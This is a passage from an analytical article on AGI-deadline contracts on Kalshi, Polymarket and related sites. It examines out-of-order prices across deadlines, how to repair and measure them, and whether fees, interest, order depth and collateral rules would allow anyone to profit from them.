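The displayed price of the January 2030 contract matched its ask, and that of the January 2031 contract matched its bid. This would happen if the last person to trade the earlier contract was a buyer and the last to trade the later one was a seller. The current bids and asks were in the right order, with the later contract one cent higher on both. To exploit the apparent reversal, a trader would have had to sell the earlier contract at 68 cents and buy the later one at 73.

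Solflare's page is undated, but the copy with these prices is from the same day. It showed 71 cents for January 2030 and 73 for January 2031. The 73 matches the ask in the table, but the 71 is not the bid, the ask or the midpoint, so Solflare may have used a different rule or collected its prices at a different hour. The later deadline was three cents cheaper by the displayed price, one cent more expensive by the midpoint and two cents more expensive on Solflare.

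Polymarket's midpoint display would have hidden this reversal. On the Kalshi ladder, it would also have hidden all three reversals of early April, but not the one between January 2029 and January 2030 on 21 April, when the midpoints were in the wrong order too. Kalshi displays the last trade price, which produces more reversals, including many that no longer reflect any offer.

Whether a reversal is visible also depends on which deadlines a site lists. Octagon AI's summary lists only the first five, at 17, 19, 28, 31 and 41 cents, which are in order. The October 2027 contract, at 40 cents, would have been sixth and out of order. Solflare displays three of the thirteen deadlines, all at least six months apart, so a reversal within 2027 or 2028 can't appear there. PredictMarketCap lists five for 28 March, in descending order of price: 62, 57, 56, 51 and 48 cents. October 2028 is missing, although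 two of the listed dates fall on either side of it. If the site lists the five most expensive contracts, October 2028 cost no more than 48 cents, and the April 2028 contract was also priced above one that ran for six months longer.

### The reversals do not stay in one place

The prices of the three longest contracts changed a great deal between March and June. The figures for 8 June are Solflare's, because its display includes all three:

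| Deadline | 28 March | About 8 April | 21 April | 8 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 56¢ | 59¢ | 62¢ | 64¢ |
| January 2030 | 57¢ | 58¢ | 58¢ | 71¢ |
| January 2031 | 62¢ | 61¢ | not recorded | 73¢ |

The January 2030 contract was one cent above January 2029 in March, one cent below it in early April, four cents below on 21 April and seven cents above in June. The April 2028 contract was three cents above July 2028 in March, but in early April it was at 46 cents and July was at 52. April 2028 was then priced below the earlier January 2028 contract, which had last traded at 50 cents.

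A lasting reversal might have a cause that readers had overlooked, such as a difference in the contracts' rules. A reversal that appears and disappears within weeks, and moves from one pair of deadlines to another, looks much more like noise in individual prices.

The June prices also help explain the odd dip in the March ladder, where the hazard for 2029 was only 2%. On Solflare's June figures, the hazard is 19% for 2029 and 7% for 2030. It seems more likely that the January 2030 contract was underpriced in spring than that traders had a good reason to expect no announcement in 2029 and abandoned it by June. The contract's midpoint rose from 58 to 70 cents between 21 April and 8 June, while the displayed price of the January 2029 contract rose by only two cents.

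Prices for nearer deadlines seem to have moved less. In mid-June, a $100 purchase of April 2028 contracts on Coinbase would have paid out $188, or about 53 cents per contract including any fees. The ask in early April was 52 cents. Coinbase reported only $245 of trading in the previous 24 hours, which suggests that a price could easily go a day or more without enough trading to test it.

### Ladders that stayed in order

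Kalshi's OpenAI contracts had no reversal in April 2026, when Solflare showed 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. These prices also imply a steady yearly chance of an announcement, given that none has come earlier. For 2027, that chance is (26 − 15) / 85, or 13%. For 2028 and 2029 together it is (44 − 26) / 74, or 24%, which is equivalent to 13% a year.

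The lack of reversals may not reflect better pricing, because this ladder is much easier to keep in order. It has only two neighboring pairs, with gaps of 11 and 18 cents. A four-cent error, the size of the largest recorded reversal in the any-company ladder, could not reverse either pair. The any-company ladder would also be in order if it had only the same three deadlines. Its last prices in early April were 28, 50 and 58 cents for before 2027, 2028 and 2030. Adding the January 2029 deadline, at 59 cents, creates a reversal with the 2030 contract.

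Contracts with close deadlines are harder to price correctly because an announcement is unlikely to fall between them. Suppose the hazard of an announcement is 13% a year, as on the OpenAI ladder, and there is a 60% chance that it hasn't happened by the first deadline. A contract with a deadline three months later should cost only about two cents more, while one with a deadline two years later should cost about 15 cents more. A five-cent spread can hide or reverse the first difference but is much too small to reverse the second.

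Manifold's yearly AGI series would be a good comparison, but only its "before 2027" deadline has a recorded price from 2026, and a reversal needs two prices. Prices on Manifold's ladder for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark stayed in order, even though two were only one point apart. Manifold's market maker always gives a current price, so old trades and who happened to trade last can't create a reversal there.

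## How often later deadlines trade below earlier ones, and how the violation is measured

In all four recorded snapshots of Kalshi's any-company ladder, a later deadline was priced at least three cents below an earlier one. Four snapshots that trackers happened to save can't establish a rate. The best available count comes from Fan and colleagues, who studied Polymarket's ladders on wars and diplomacy rather than AI. They checked 12,573 ladder-days (one ladder on one day) and found a later deadline priced more than two cents below an earlier one on only 0.6% of them, or about 75.

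### Why the count is so low

Fan and colleagues took 3,686 Polymarket markets on geopolitical conflicts and grouped those whose questions matched once the date was removed, such as all markets on whether the US would strike Iran by some date. This produced 338 ladders with 1,551 contracts. They priced each contract at its last trade before midnight UTC, after discarding trades under a dollar and wash trades, which leave the traders' positions unchanged.

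Last prices caused most of the apparent reversals on Kalshi's AGI ladder. This count reduces that problem by including a contract on a given day only if it traded in the previous three days, and a ladder only if at least two of its deadlines qualify. Of the 338 ladders, 56 never met that condition.

The three-day rule removes the contracts where reversals are most likely. A reversal often appears when a new trade moves one contract while its neighbor still shows an older price. After three days without a trade, the neighbor drops out of the ladder, which also removes the reversal. The day then counts as orderly if at least two contracts remain, and is left out of the total if not.

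Kalshi's January 2030 contract, for example, stood at 58 cents in early April 2026 and again on 21 April, both times below the January 2029 contract. If nobody traded it in between, the rule would have excluded it by 21 April, and that day's four-cent reversal would not have counted. But the midpoints were also out of order that day, so the rule can exclude real inconsistencies as well as false ones.

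The conflict ladders differ from the AGI ladder in other ways. Their contracts attracted 9.3 million trades, an average of about 6,000 each, whereas Coinbase reported $245 of trading in the April 2028 AGI contract over one day in June. The conflict ladders average fewer than five contracts, so they have fewer pairs that could fall out of order than a ladder with thirteen deadlines. Three of the seven reversals on Kalshi's ladder were one cent each, so the two-cent threshold would have excluded them.

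The 0.6% can also include reversals that no trader could have exploited. Two contracts can qualify with trades almost three days apart, which is a long time in a military crisis, and even simultaneous trades can fall on opposite sides of the bid-ask spread. Fan and colleagues leave other platforms and other kinds of events to future work. Their figure is good evidence that heavily traded deadlines are rarely priced out of order, but it can't be applied to AI ladders, whose far deadlines may go days without a trade.

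### Putting a ladder back in order

A reversal implies a negative probability for the period between two deadlines, so Fan and colleagues had to repair the disordered ladders before using them. They used isotonic regression, which finds the correctly ordered prices whose squared differences from the quoted ones have the smallest total. Miriam Ayer and four co-authors published a method in 1955 that is simple enough to do by hand:

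1. Start at the earliest deadline and compare each price with the next one.
2. If the next price is lower, replace both with their average.
3. If that average is lower than the price before it, average all of them together, counting each original price once. Repeat until nothing earlier is higher.
4. Continue to the last deadline.

The any-company prices of 28 March 2026, which PredictMarketCap copied from Kalshi, need a single correction:

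| Deadline | Quoted price | Repaired price |
|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | 51¢ | 49.5¢ |
| July 2028 | 48¢ | 49.5¢ |
| January 2029 | 56¢ | 56¢ |
| January 2030 | 57¢ | 57¢ |
| January 2031 | 62¢ | 62¢ |

Moving both prices to 49.5 cents restores order with the smallest total squared change, 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. Raising July to 51 cents and leaving April alone gives 3² = 9, and so does lowering only April to 48.

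The repair sometimes has to average more than two prices. The March list omits October 2028, which probably traded at 48 cents or less. If it traded at 45, averaging April and July would give 49.5 each, still above October, so all three would become (51 + 48 + 45) / 3 = 48. The repaired price for April 2028 therefore depends on which other deadlines a tracker copies.

The repair comes with a guarantee. Every possible outcome of a ladder is itself in order, because the contracts that pay nothing come before the ones that pay a dollar. Moving the prices to the closest ordered set therefore brings them closer to whatever happens. One can check this on the reversed March pair by squaring the difference between each price, in dollars, and what the contract pays:

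| When a company first announces AGI | Error of 51¢ and 48¢ | Error of 49.5¢ and 49.5¢ |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2028 | 0.5105 | 0.5101 |
| From April to June 2028 | 0.5305 | 0.5001 |
| July 2028 or later, or never | 0.4905 | 0.4901 |

The repaired prices have the smaller error in every row, but the improvement is less than a tenth of one percent unless the announcement falls in the three months between the deadlines.

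Repaired prices can be better than the raw quotes and still be poor estimates. In early April, the last traded prices for January 2029 and January 2030 were 59 and 58 cents. Isotonic regression changes both to 58.5. But traders were then bidding 59 cents for the January 2029 contract and 61 for January 2030, so a seller could have got more than the repaired price for either. The bid-ask midpoints, 61 and 61.5, needed no repair. The 58 was an old price, and the calculation gave it as much weight as the newer one. A weighted version can favor fresh prices, but someone has to choose the weights.

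### Whether an event happens, and when

Once a ladder is in order, Fan and colleagues write each price as π × G. The price of the last deadline, π, is the probability that the event happens within the period the ladder covers. G is the probability that the event happens by a given deadline if it happens within that period.

For the repaired March ladder, π is 62%, meaning traders gave a 62% chance of an announcement before 2031. G is 80% for both April and July 2028, 90% for January 2029 and 92% for January 2030, so if an announcement came before 2031, traders gave a 90% chance that it would come before 2029. Most reversals affect only G. Of the seven on Kalshi's ladder, only the one on 8 June involved the last deadline. Isotonic regression changes the two reversed prices, 72 and 69 cents, to 70.5 cents each, which raises π by 1.5 points.

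Fan and colleagues measure how much information each part contains by scoring each ladder with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the score splits exactly into a part for whether AGI is announced before 2031 and a part for when. Suppose a company announces AGI in the second half of 2028. The March ladder gave that outcome a probability of 56 − 49.5 = 6.5%, which is the 62% chance of an announcement before 2031 times the 10.5% chance that such an announcement would come in that half-year. In base 2, the score is −3.94, of which −0.69 is for whether and −3.25 is for when. If there is no announcement before 2031, the score is the logarithm of 38%, or −1.40, and the timing part is zero.

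The repaired ladder assigns zero probability to an announcement between April and July 2028, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Fan and colleagues avoid taking the logarithm of zero by raising any probability below 0.5% to 0.5%.

They then compared the prices with simpler forecasts. To predict whether an event would happen, the simpler forecast used how often events had happened on ladders of similar length. To predict when, it used the same π and a constant daily hazard. Timing made up only 13% of the information that the prices added, and changing the 0.5% floor to 0.1% or 1% left this share at 12% or 13%. When π was below 20%, the prices predicted timing worse than the constant-hazard forecast did.

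The dates that prices implied were often far off, even just before the event. For 50 events, Fan and colleagues took the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more one day beforehand as the expected date. In 42 cases that date fell after the event, by a median of 18 days, and in the other eight no deadline reached 50 cents. Traders' gains and losses from timing still came to $836 million, compared with $662 million from whether the events happened.

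If AGI ladders resemble the conflict ladders in this respect, a small reversal between neighboring deadlines affects the part of the ladder that contained little information.

### The profit that inconsistent prices guarantee

An inconsistency can also be measured in money. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) wanted a way to evaluate AI systems that predict events years ahead. Because such predictions can't be scored yet, they test whether the predictions are consistent with one another. One of their ten checks is containment, the rule behind monotonicity.

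Their measure treats a forecaster's probabilities as the prices of an automated market maker. A trader who moves the price of Yes from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) dollars if the answer is Yes and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is No, where a negative number is a loss. The size of the inconsistency is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. Prices have to respond to trades because otherwise the trader could repeat the same bets without limit.

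For the March pair, the trader's best move is to bring both prices to 49.5 cents, which means selling April 2028 and buying July 2028:

| When a company first announces AGI | Gain on April 2028 | Gain on July 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2028 | −2.99¢ | +3.08¢ | +0.09¢ |
| From April to June 2028 | +3.02¢ | +3.08¢ | +6.1¢ |
| July 2028 or later, or never | +3.02¢ | −2.93¢ | +0.09¢ |

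The guaranteed profit is 0.09 cents, or $0.0009. A formula that Paleka and colleagues derived for two wordings of the same question gives the same answer for a reversed pair with prices p and q:

profit = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

Near 50 cents, this profit is roughly the square of the reversal, so doubling the reversal quadruples it. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches $0.01, which near 50 cents takes a reversal of ten cents. None of the seven reversals on Kalshi's ladder comes close to that. By the same standard, language models did much worse than the AGI ladder. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed 27% of the containment checks built from Manifold and Metaculus questions and 18% of those built from news articles.

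The same formula gives much larger values when prices are near 0 or 100 cents. A three-cent reversal between contracts at 4 and 1 cents yields a profit of just over $0.01, eleven times the figure for 51 and 48. This makes sense in terms of odds, since a 4% event is four times as likely as a 1% event.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, keep the prices fixed and instead limit the trader's total stake to one unit. For a reversed pair, the trader sells half a contract of the earlier deadline and buys half a contract of the later one. The guaranteed profit is half the reversal, or 1.5 cents for the March pair. Andrews and Sarkar also prove that this profit equals the smallest change that would make the prices consistent, measured by the largest move in any single price. It therefore matches the 1.5 cents by which isotonic regression moved each March price.

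Their measure gives a fall from 4 cents to 1 cent between deadlines the same score as a fall from 51 to 48. For a whole ladder, it counts only the largest fall from an earlier deadline's price to a later one's. The early April ladder had three reversals but scores 2 cents, the same as if it had only the four-cent reversal. Isotonic regression would take all three into account.

Both profit measures assume that somebody will trade at the displayed price. The last column below replaces that assumption with the actual bids and asks:

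| Displayed prices in 2026 | Repaired price | Profit, Paleka and colleagues | Profit, Andrews and Sarkar | Net cost of the trade at the real bid and ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March, 51¢ and 48¢ | 49.5¢ | 0.09¢ | 1.5¢ | not recorded |
| About 8 April, 50¢ and 46¢ | 48¢ | 0.16¢ | 2¢ | 10¢ |
| 21 April, 62¢ and 58¢ | 60¢ | 0.17¢ | 2¢ | 6¢ |
| 8 June, 72¢ and 69¢ | 70.5¢ | 0.11¢ | 1.5¢ | 5¢ |

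In all three cases with recorded quotes, traders could not have collected the "guaranteed" profit. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) likewise distinguishes Polymarket prices that break a logical bound from prices that traders can exploit through the platform's own mechanisms. Violations there were more common where traders could not convert their contracts into cash before the event resolved.

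Consistent forecasts can also be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues used their guaranteed-profit trade to correct the forecasts of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The corrected forecasts were more consistent with the targeted rules but not reliably more accurate.

### Logically linked markets on Polymarket

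Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) searched real trades for inconsistencies in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* and found far more than Fan's group did. They examined 17,218 Yes/No questions from Polymarket markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. For 7,051 of these, or 41%, Yes and No together at some point seemed to cost at least five cents less than the dollar they were sure to pay. Of the 1,578 markets with several mutually exclusive outcomes, 662 broke the sum rule at some point.

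Saguillo and colleagues' treatment of old prices probably inflates these counts. They carried a last price forward for about two and a half hours and then set it to zero, so if Yes traded and No did not, the two together would soon appear to cost much less than a dollar. That would explain why every violation they found within a single question was in this direction, and why the median gain was about 60 cents on the dollar. Their estimate of what traders earned, $39.6 million, doesn't have this problem because it comes from actual trades.

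To find links between separate markets, the researchers had an AI model read pairs of markets and list which combinations of answers were possible. Among 46,360 pairs of political markets that ended on the day of the 2024 US election, the model flagged 1,576 as dependent. A program narrowed these to 374, and the researchers read those and kept 13. One typical pair covered which party would win Georgia and by what margin. Among 2,267 pairs outside the election, there was one candidate, and it did not meet the researchers' definition.

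Traders earned about $95,000 from the four linked pairs for which Saguillo and colleagues give totals, about a quarter of one percent of the $39.6 million. None of that could have come from inconsistent prices across deadlines, because the search compared only markets with the same end date. It would not have compared a contract for an announcement before 2029 with one for an announcement before 2031.

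The definition of a link would have excluded deadline ladders anyway, because it requires a set of answers in one market to be true exactly when a set in the other is true. On a deadline ladder, "before 2029" implies "before 2031" but not the reverse. The candidate link from outside the election failed for a similar reason. It joined two markets on the number of named storms, where "more than 25" implies "more than 14" but the answers don't otherwise match. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, do define one-way links, which they call subset relations, and their definition fits every pair on a deadline ladder.

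The $95,000 therefore doesn't estimate the profit available from reversed deadlines. The election pairs are still a useful comparison, because they belonged to the busiest event on Polymarket that year. Even there, Saguillo and colleagues found that opportunities across linked markets appeared mostly when trading was thin, and that the maximum profit from one averaged around $100. They used completed trades, which don't show how many more contracts were on offer. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) uses snapshots of the order book instead, and finds that the small number of contracts available at the best prices limited profit there too.

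## What it would take to profit from a reversed pair

To profit from a reversal, a trader sells the contract that costs too much and buys the one that costs too little. On Kalshi, that means buying No on the earlier deadline and Yes on the later one, in equal numbers. For the April and July 2028 deadlines, which PredictMarketCap showed in the wrong order on 28 March 2026, one contract of each pays as follows:

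| When a company first announces AGI | No on "before April 2028" | Yes on "before July 2028" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2028 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| From April to June 2028 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| July 2028 or later, or never | $1 | $0 | $1 |

With one exception, the trader gets at least a dollar whatever happens in AI. The trader could lose on both contracts if Kalshi lists the later deadline after a disputed announcement and then accepts that announcement.

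### Three cents over two years

If traders could have bought at the March prices of 51 cents for April and 48 cents for July, No on April would have cost 49 cents and Yes on July 48 cents, a total of 97 cents for a payout of at least a dollar. If no company announced AGI before April 2028, the No contract would pay its dollar then, two years after the purchase. A gain of 3 cents on 97 over two years is about 1.5% a year. An earlier announcement would mean an earlier payout, so the same 3 cents would be a 3.1% annual return if the announcement came after one year.

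That is less than the money could earn elsewhere. If a trader can get an interest rate r on other investments, a dollar due in T years is worth e^(−rT) today. The pair costs 1 − g, where g is the size of the reversal, so buying it makes sense only if

g > 1 − e^(−rT)

At 4% interest, with two years until the earlier deadline, a reversal must exceed 1 − e^(−0.08), or 7.7 cents, to be worth trading on. The largest reversal on record for Kalshi's AGI ladder is four cents. The threshold shrinks as the earlier deadline approaches, and a three-cent reversal becomes worth trading on when that deadline is about nine months away.

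Four percent is close to what traders seem to demand for this kind of wait. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) uses the same formula to study near-certain Polymarket contracts. For months, No on "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" cost about 96 cents, so a buyer would have earned roughly 4.2% for tying up the money for most of a year. Among contracts that held a price of at least 90 cents for a week, Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain outcomes cost less the further off settlement was, and that a discount for waiting explained about half to nine-tenths of that pattern. Their estimates are probably somewhat high, because a price of 96 cents can also reflect a little real doubt.

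A trader who does have an opinion about AI may accept a smaller gap, because the pair sometimes pays two dollars. If m is the chance that the first announcement falls between the deadlines, the threshold becomes approximately

g > 1 − (1 + m)e^(−rT)

The repaired March ladder implies a hazard of about 26% a year up to July 2028, which puts m at about 4% for the three months from April and lowers the threshold from 7.7 cents to 4.0. The same hazard makes an announcement before April 2028 fairly likely, in which case the guaranteed dollar would arrive early. Counting that lowers the threshold further, to about 2.2 cents, which is less than the three-cent reversal.

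A trader who trusted the prices for the other deadlines could have expected to beat 4% interest by less than a cent per pair. But this is a bet on when AGI is announced. If no company announces it before July 2028, the trader still earns 1.5% a year.

Interest on open positions changes the calculation more reliably. Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year in early December 2026, so a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere would give up only about half a percent a year by holding the pair, and the threshold for the guaranteed dollar alone would fall to about one cent. However, Kalshi can change the rate at any time, so a trader can't count on it for the full length of a two-year position.

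### Fees

Even a trader who doesn't mind waiting has to pay to trade. A fee schedule that Kalshi filed with the CFTC in 2022 lists a general fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars for a contract at price P, and no fee for settlement. *Series Fee Changes*, a record of Kalshi's fees since October 2025 from the data provider Allium, gives the same formula for takers, who accept posted offers. The fee is highest at a price of 50 cents, at 1.75 cents a contract.

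The AGI contracts for 2028 traded near 50 cents, so fees on the March pair would have been about 3.5 cents, or 1.75 per contract, which is more than the 3-cent reversal. The fees would have raised the pair's total cost from 97 cents to about 100.5, turning a guaranteed gain into a small loss in two of the three outcomes.

Only three of the seven reversals on the AGI ladder were larger than the fees, even at the displayed prices. The four-cent reversals of early April and 21 April would have left profits of 0.5 and 0.65 cents after fees. The three-cent reversal of 8 June would have left less than a tenth of a cent, and only because fees are lower at prices around 70 cents.

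This table puts the cost of waiting and the fees together for a pair like the one in March, with 4% interest available elsewhere:

| What the trader takes into account | Smallest gap before fees | Smallest gap after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dollar due in April 2028 | 7.7¢ | 11.2¢ |
| Also a 4% chance of a second dollar | 4.0¢ | 7.5¢ |
| Also the chance of early payment | 2.2¢ | 5.7¢ |
| Only the dollar due in April 2028, with 3.5% interest from Kalshi | about 1¢ | about 4.6¢ |

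Makers, who post the offers, can avoid most of this cost. According to Allium, they pay nothing on Kalshi's standard schedule, and in markets that do charge them, the fee formula is a quarter of the taker's. Some markets have their own rates, according to Kalshi's help page *Fees*, so a trader would need to check the rates for the AGI ladder before relying on these figures.

But a maker can't be sure of getting both contracts. If someone accepts the April offer and nobody accepts the July one, the maker holds only a bet that no company will announce AGI before April 2028. That bet can lose 49 cents, and the trade was supposed to earn three.

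Selling the pair early adds a second round of fees. If the March prices had both moved to 49.5 cents a week later, the trader could in principle have sold No for 50.5 cents and Yes for 49.5 and received the dollar two years early. As a taker in both the purchase and the sale, the trader would have paid about seven cents in fees on a gain of three cents.

### The trade at real bids and asks

The March calculation assumes that someone would have traded at the displayed prices. For other dates the actual offers are on record, and the pair cost more than a dollar every time:

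| Date in 2026 | Deadlines | No on the earlier | Yes on the later | Cost | Cost with fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 April | July and October 2027 | 61¢ | 41¢ | 102¢ | 105.4¢ |
| About 8 April | January and April 2028 | 58¢ | 52¢ | 110¢ | 113.5¢ |
| About 8 April | January 2029 and January 2030 | 41¢ | 62¢ | 103¢ | 106.3¢ |
| 21 April | January 2029 and January 2030 | 44¢ | 62¢ | 106¢ | 109.4¢ |
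| 8 June | January 2030 and January 2031 | 32¢ | 73¢ | 105¢ | 107.9¢ |

The April 8 prices come from Octagon AI, which lists what a buyer would pay for Yes and for No. In the other rows, the price of No is $1 minus the bid for Yes.

The pair for January 2029 and January 2030 stands out because even its midpoints were in the wrong order on 21 April. A trader would have paid 106 cents, or 109.4 with fees, for a guaranteed dollar by January 2029 and a second dollar if the first announcement came during 2029. Ignoring interest, the second dollar cost 9.4 cents, which would be fair if that outcome had a 9.4% chance. By 8 June, prices on Solflare implied a 7% chance, so the pair was not a cheap way to bet on an announcement in 2029.

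A guaranteed profit on 21 April required the bid for January 2029 to exceed the ask for January 2030 by more than the fees. The ask was 62 cents and the fees were about 3.4 cents, so the bid needed to be at least 66 cents, but the highest bid was 56 cents.

### How many contracts a trader could buy

A trader also needs enough contracts on offer for the profit to be worth the effort. The number available at each price is called the depth of the order book. Since the trade requires equal numbers of both contracts, the contract with less depth limits the size of the trade.

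In the inflation contract's order book of May 2025, the best bid was for only 60 contracts. If the earlier deadline in a reversed pair had a similar bid, a trader could complete 60 pairs before having to accept a lower price. At three cents a pair, the gain would be $1.80, less than the fees of about $2.10 on contracts priced near 50 cents.

The AGI contracts are unlikely to offer much more. Octagon AI reports that 5,024 contracts for the July 2026 deadline had traded by early April. Even if a trader had managed to buy that many of the March pair, they would have put up $4,873 for a gain of $151 by April 2028, which is less than the $176 in fees. Coinbase reported $245 of trading in the April 2028 contract over one day in June. That is about 460 contracts, and closing a three-cent gap on all of them would earn $14 before fees.

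### Getting the money back before the deadline

The wait would matter much less if the trader could collect the guaranteed dollar straight away. Polymarket allows something like this for questions with mutually exclusive answers. Suppose one of three candidates, A, B and C, must win. No on A and No on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. A dollar in cash plus Yes on C pays the same. Polymarket lets traders swap the two Nos for the dollar and the Yes at any time before the result, so a trader who finds the Nos too cheap can buy them, convert them, sell the Yes and use the money again. Polymarket has no operation for converting Yes to No.

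*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, an August 2026 study from the Technical University of Munich, uses this difference to test how much early access to the money matters. The researchers rebuilt Polymarket's order books for sampled hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026. Each time an offer changed, they calculated what a full set of contracts would cost after fees, given the available prices and quantities. They found 36 episodes of profitable mispricing in the direction where traders could convert their contracts, and 2,098 in the direction where traders would have had to wait for the result.

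The mispricing also seemed to disappear faster in the direction where conversion was possible. The median episode there lasted 8 seconds, compared with 16 in the other direction, but the 8-second figure comes from only five episodes. The researchers could not measure the full length of the longest episodes, since 366 of the 624 they tried to time lasted nearly the whole hour they observed.

Traders made almost all their money by converting. In separate records that run mostly through 2025, the Munich researchers attribute $1.086 million of profit to conversions and $32,283 to traders who bought a complete set without converting it. On Polymarket's current order books, 5,923 of these unconverted sets earned an average of just under $5 each. About half of that profit came from sets of No contracts, which the traders could have converted. The researchers suggest that some of these traders may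 have bought so close to the result that they lost little by waiting. The conversion figure is inexact because it includes estimated values for contracts that traders still held, but the difference is far too large to be explained by those estimates.

Conversion may not be the only reason for the gap. The two directions involve different contracts, and a mispricing can end without anyone trading against it. The researchers found roughly equal numbers of profitable episodes in both directions on an older version of Polymarket, which had no conversion. That supports their explanation, though the older version also had a different trading system and far fewer trades.

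Conversion would suit a deadline ladder well. The reversed pair pays $2 if the announcement falls between the two dates and $1 otherwise, which is the same as $1 in cash plus a contract that pays $1 if the announcement falls between them. An exchange could give a trader both in return for the pair. Polymarket's conversion doesn't do this because it requires exactly one answer to be right, and several deadlines on a ladder can be right together. In the three-way race, at least one of any two Nos must win, but on a ladder, No on "before 2029" and No on "before 2030" both lose if a company announces AGI in 2028, so there is no guaranteed dollar to return.

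According to Polymarket's *Mutually Exclusive Collateral Return*, the company's separate exchange for US customers reduces the money a trader must set aside when bets against different answers to one question offset each other. The answers must again be mutually exclusive, so deadlines on a ladder don't qualify.

Kalshi's rules come much closer. The reversed pair has the same structure as the airport check-in example, in which Kalshi returns the guaranteed dollar at purchase. In an earlier explanation, Kalshi said one purpose of the arrangement is to encourage consistent prices across related markets, since traders can collect a free profit when prices are out of line.

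It is unclear whether this covers the AGI ladder. Kalshi sets eligibility for each event as a whole and can't change it once there are orders or trades. Its airport example uses numbers, not dates. Its earlier explanation includes a question about when a bill will become law, but each contract there covers one month, so only one can pay out. A trader would have to check whether the AGI ladder has the mark that Kalshi puts on eligible groups on its site. New customers would also have to turn the feature on, because it is off by default.

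If the ladder does qualify, the cost of waiting disappears. At the March prices, a trader would pay 97 cents and immediately get a dollar back, while keeping a chance at another dollar in 2028. Fees would turn the three-cent gain into a half-cent cost. At a probability of about 4%, the chance would be worth nearly four cents, so the trade would be attractive if those prices were really available.

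Kalshi warns that traders may be unable to sell positions after it has returned their collateral. If they can sell, the exchange takes back the dollar it advanced, so someone who sold the No contract for 60 cents would see their cash fall by 40 cents.

Even with the collateral returned at once, the trader would have lost money at the real quotes. On 21 April, they would have paid 106 cents and received a dollar back, losing six cents before fees.

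## Gaps between markets that define AGI differently

A reversal on one ladder is easy to recognize because the contracts differ only in their dates. A price gap between ladders or exchanges is harder to interpret because it may only reflect a difference between the questions. Gebele and Matthes sort pairs of markets by listing the outcomes in which each one pays Yes. If the lists are identical, the markets are equivalent and should cost the same. If one list lies wholly inside the other, containment applies, and the market with the shorter list should cost no more than the other. Gebele and Matthes call every other pair "independent", which here means only that neither list contains the other.

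AGI markets include pairs of all these kinds:

| Two markets | Link between them | What consistent prices require |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027, on Polymarket and on Kalshi | The same event, if both exchanges accept the same statements | Equal prices |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027; any company does | An announcement by OpenAI is one by some company | The OpenAI contract costs no more |
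| OpenAI announces AGI; AGI exists by Manifold's definition | None, since a company can claim AGI without having it, or have it and keep quiet | Nothing |

Prices can be inconsistent in the first two pairs but not in the third. They can also be inconsistent for two markets that can't both resolve Yes, if the Yes prices add up to more than a dollar, but the table has no such pair. Whether two markets are equivalent, or one contains the other, depends on their resolution rules.

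### A part that cost more than the whole

On 17 June 2026, the contract for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 stood at 13% on Polymarket and 5% on Kalshi. Kalshi's contract for any company announcing AGI before 2027 stood at 12%. Polymarket's price was eight points above Kalshi's for what looks like the same event, and one point above Kalshi's for a broader event that includes it.

The one-point excess understates the disagreement, because a contract on any company announcing AGI should cost more than one on OpenAI alone. Kalshi's prices imply a 7% chance (12 − 5) that another company would announce AGI and OpenAI would not. Adding that to Polymarket's 13% for OpenAI gives about 20% for any company, eight points above Kalshi's actual price of 12%.

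A trader could have tried to exploit either gap by buying No on Polymarket for 87 cents and Yes on Kalshi. With Kalshi's any-company contract at 12 cents, the pair cost 99 cents and would pay at least a dollar, or two dollars if only a company other than OpenAI announced AGI. Kalshi's fee of about 0.7 cents on that contract would have taken most of the guaranteed one-cent profit. With Kalshi's OpenAI contract at 5 cents, the pair cost 92 cents and would pay a dollar by the end of December, a return of about 17% a year before fees. That is far more than the interest a trader would give up by waiting.

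Both calculations assume that someone would trade at the displayed prices. Among the May trades on Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, one trader bought Yes on Polymarket at 12 cents and sold it at 10.6 within the same hour. A spread of that size could account for a one-cent excess but not an eight-cent gap, so the explanation for that gap would have to lie on Kalshi's side. If Kalshi's 5% was an old sale at the bid, the ask would have had to be about 13 cents to close the gap. An eight-cent spread is wide for these contracts, but the any-company contract for January 2029 had a nine-cent spread in April.

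Recent prices also suggest that the two exchanges had diverged. Solflare showed Kalshi's OpenAI contract at 15% in April. If the daily chance of an announcement had stayed the same, the price would have fallen to about 11% by 17 June, but it was 5%. The any-company contract would have fallen from a midpoint of 25.5 cents to about 20, but it stood at 12. So Kalshi's traders had become much more doubtful about 2026. Polymarket's price was between 11 and 12 cents in May, 12% on 3 June according to ClearMarket, and 13% two weeks later, even though less time remained.

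On 17 June, Kalshi's "before 2030" contracts were at 45% for OpenAI and 70% for any company, which is the order containment requires. OpenAI's price was 42% of the any-company price for "before 2027" and 64% for "before 2030". The rise makes sense because the OpenAI contract doesn't require OpenAI to be first. If a rival announces AGI in 2027, OpenAI has more than two years to make the same claim, and it would have a strong motive to. But the "before 2030" prices are 25 points apart, so each could be wrong by ten points and the pair would still satisfy containment.

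### How much the wording explains

ClearMarket and Solflare reproduce the rules, and the three contracts differ in several clauses:

| Clause | Polymarket, OpenAI | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company |
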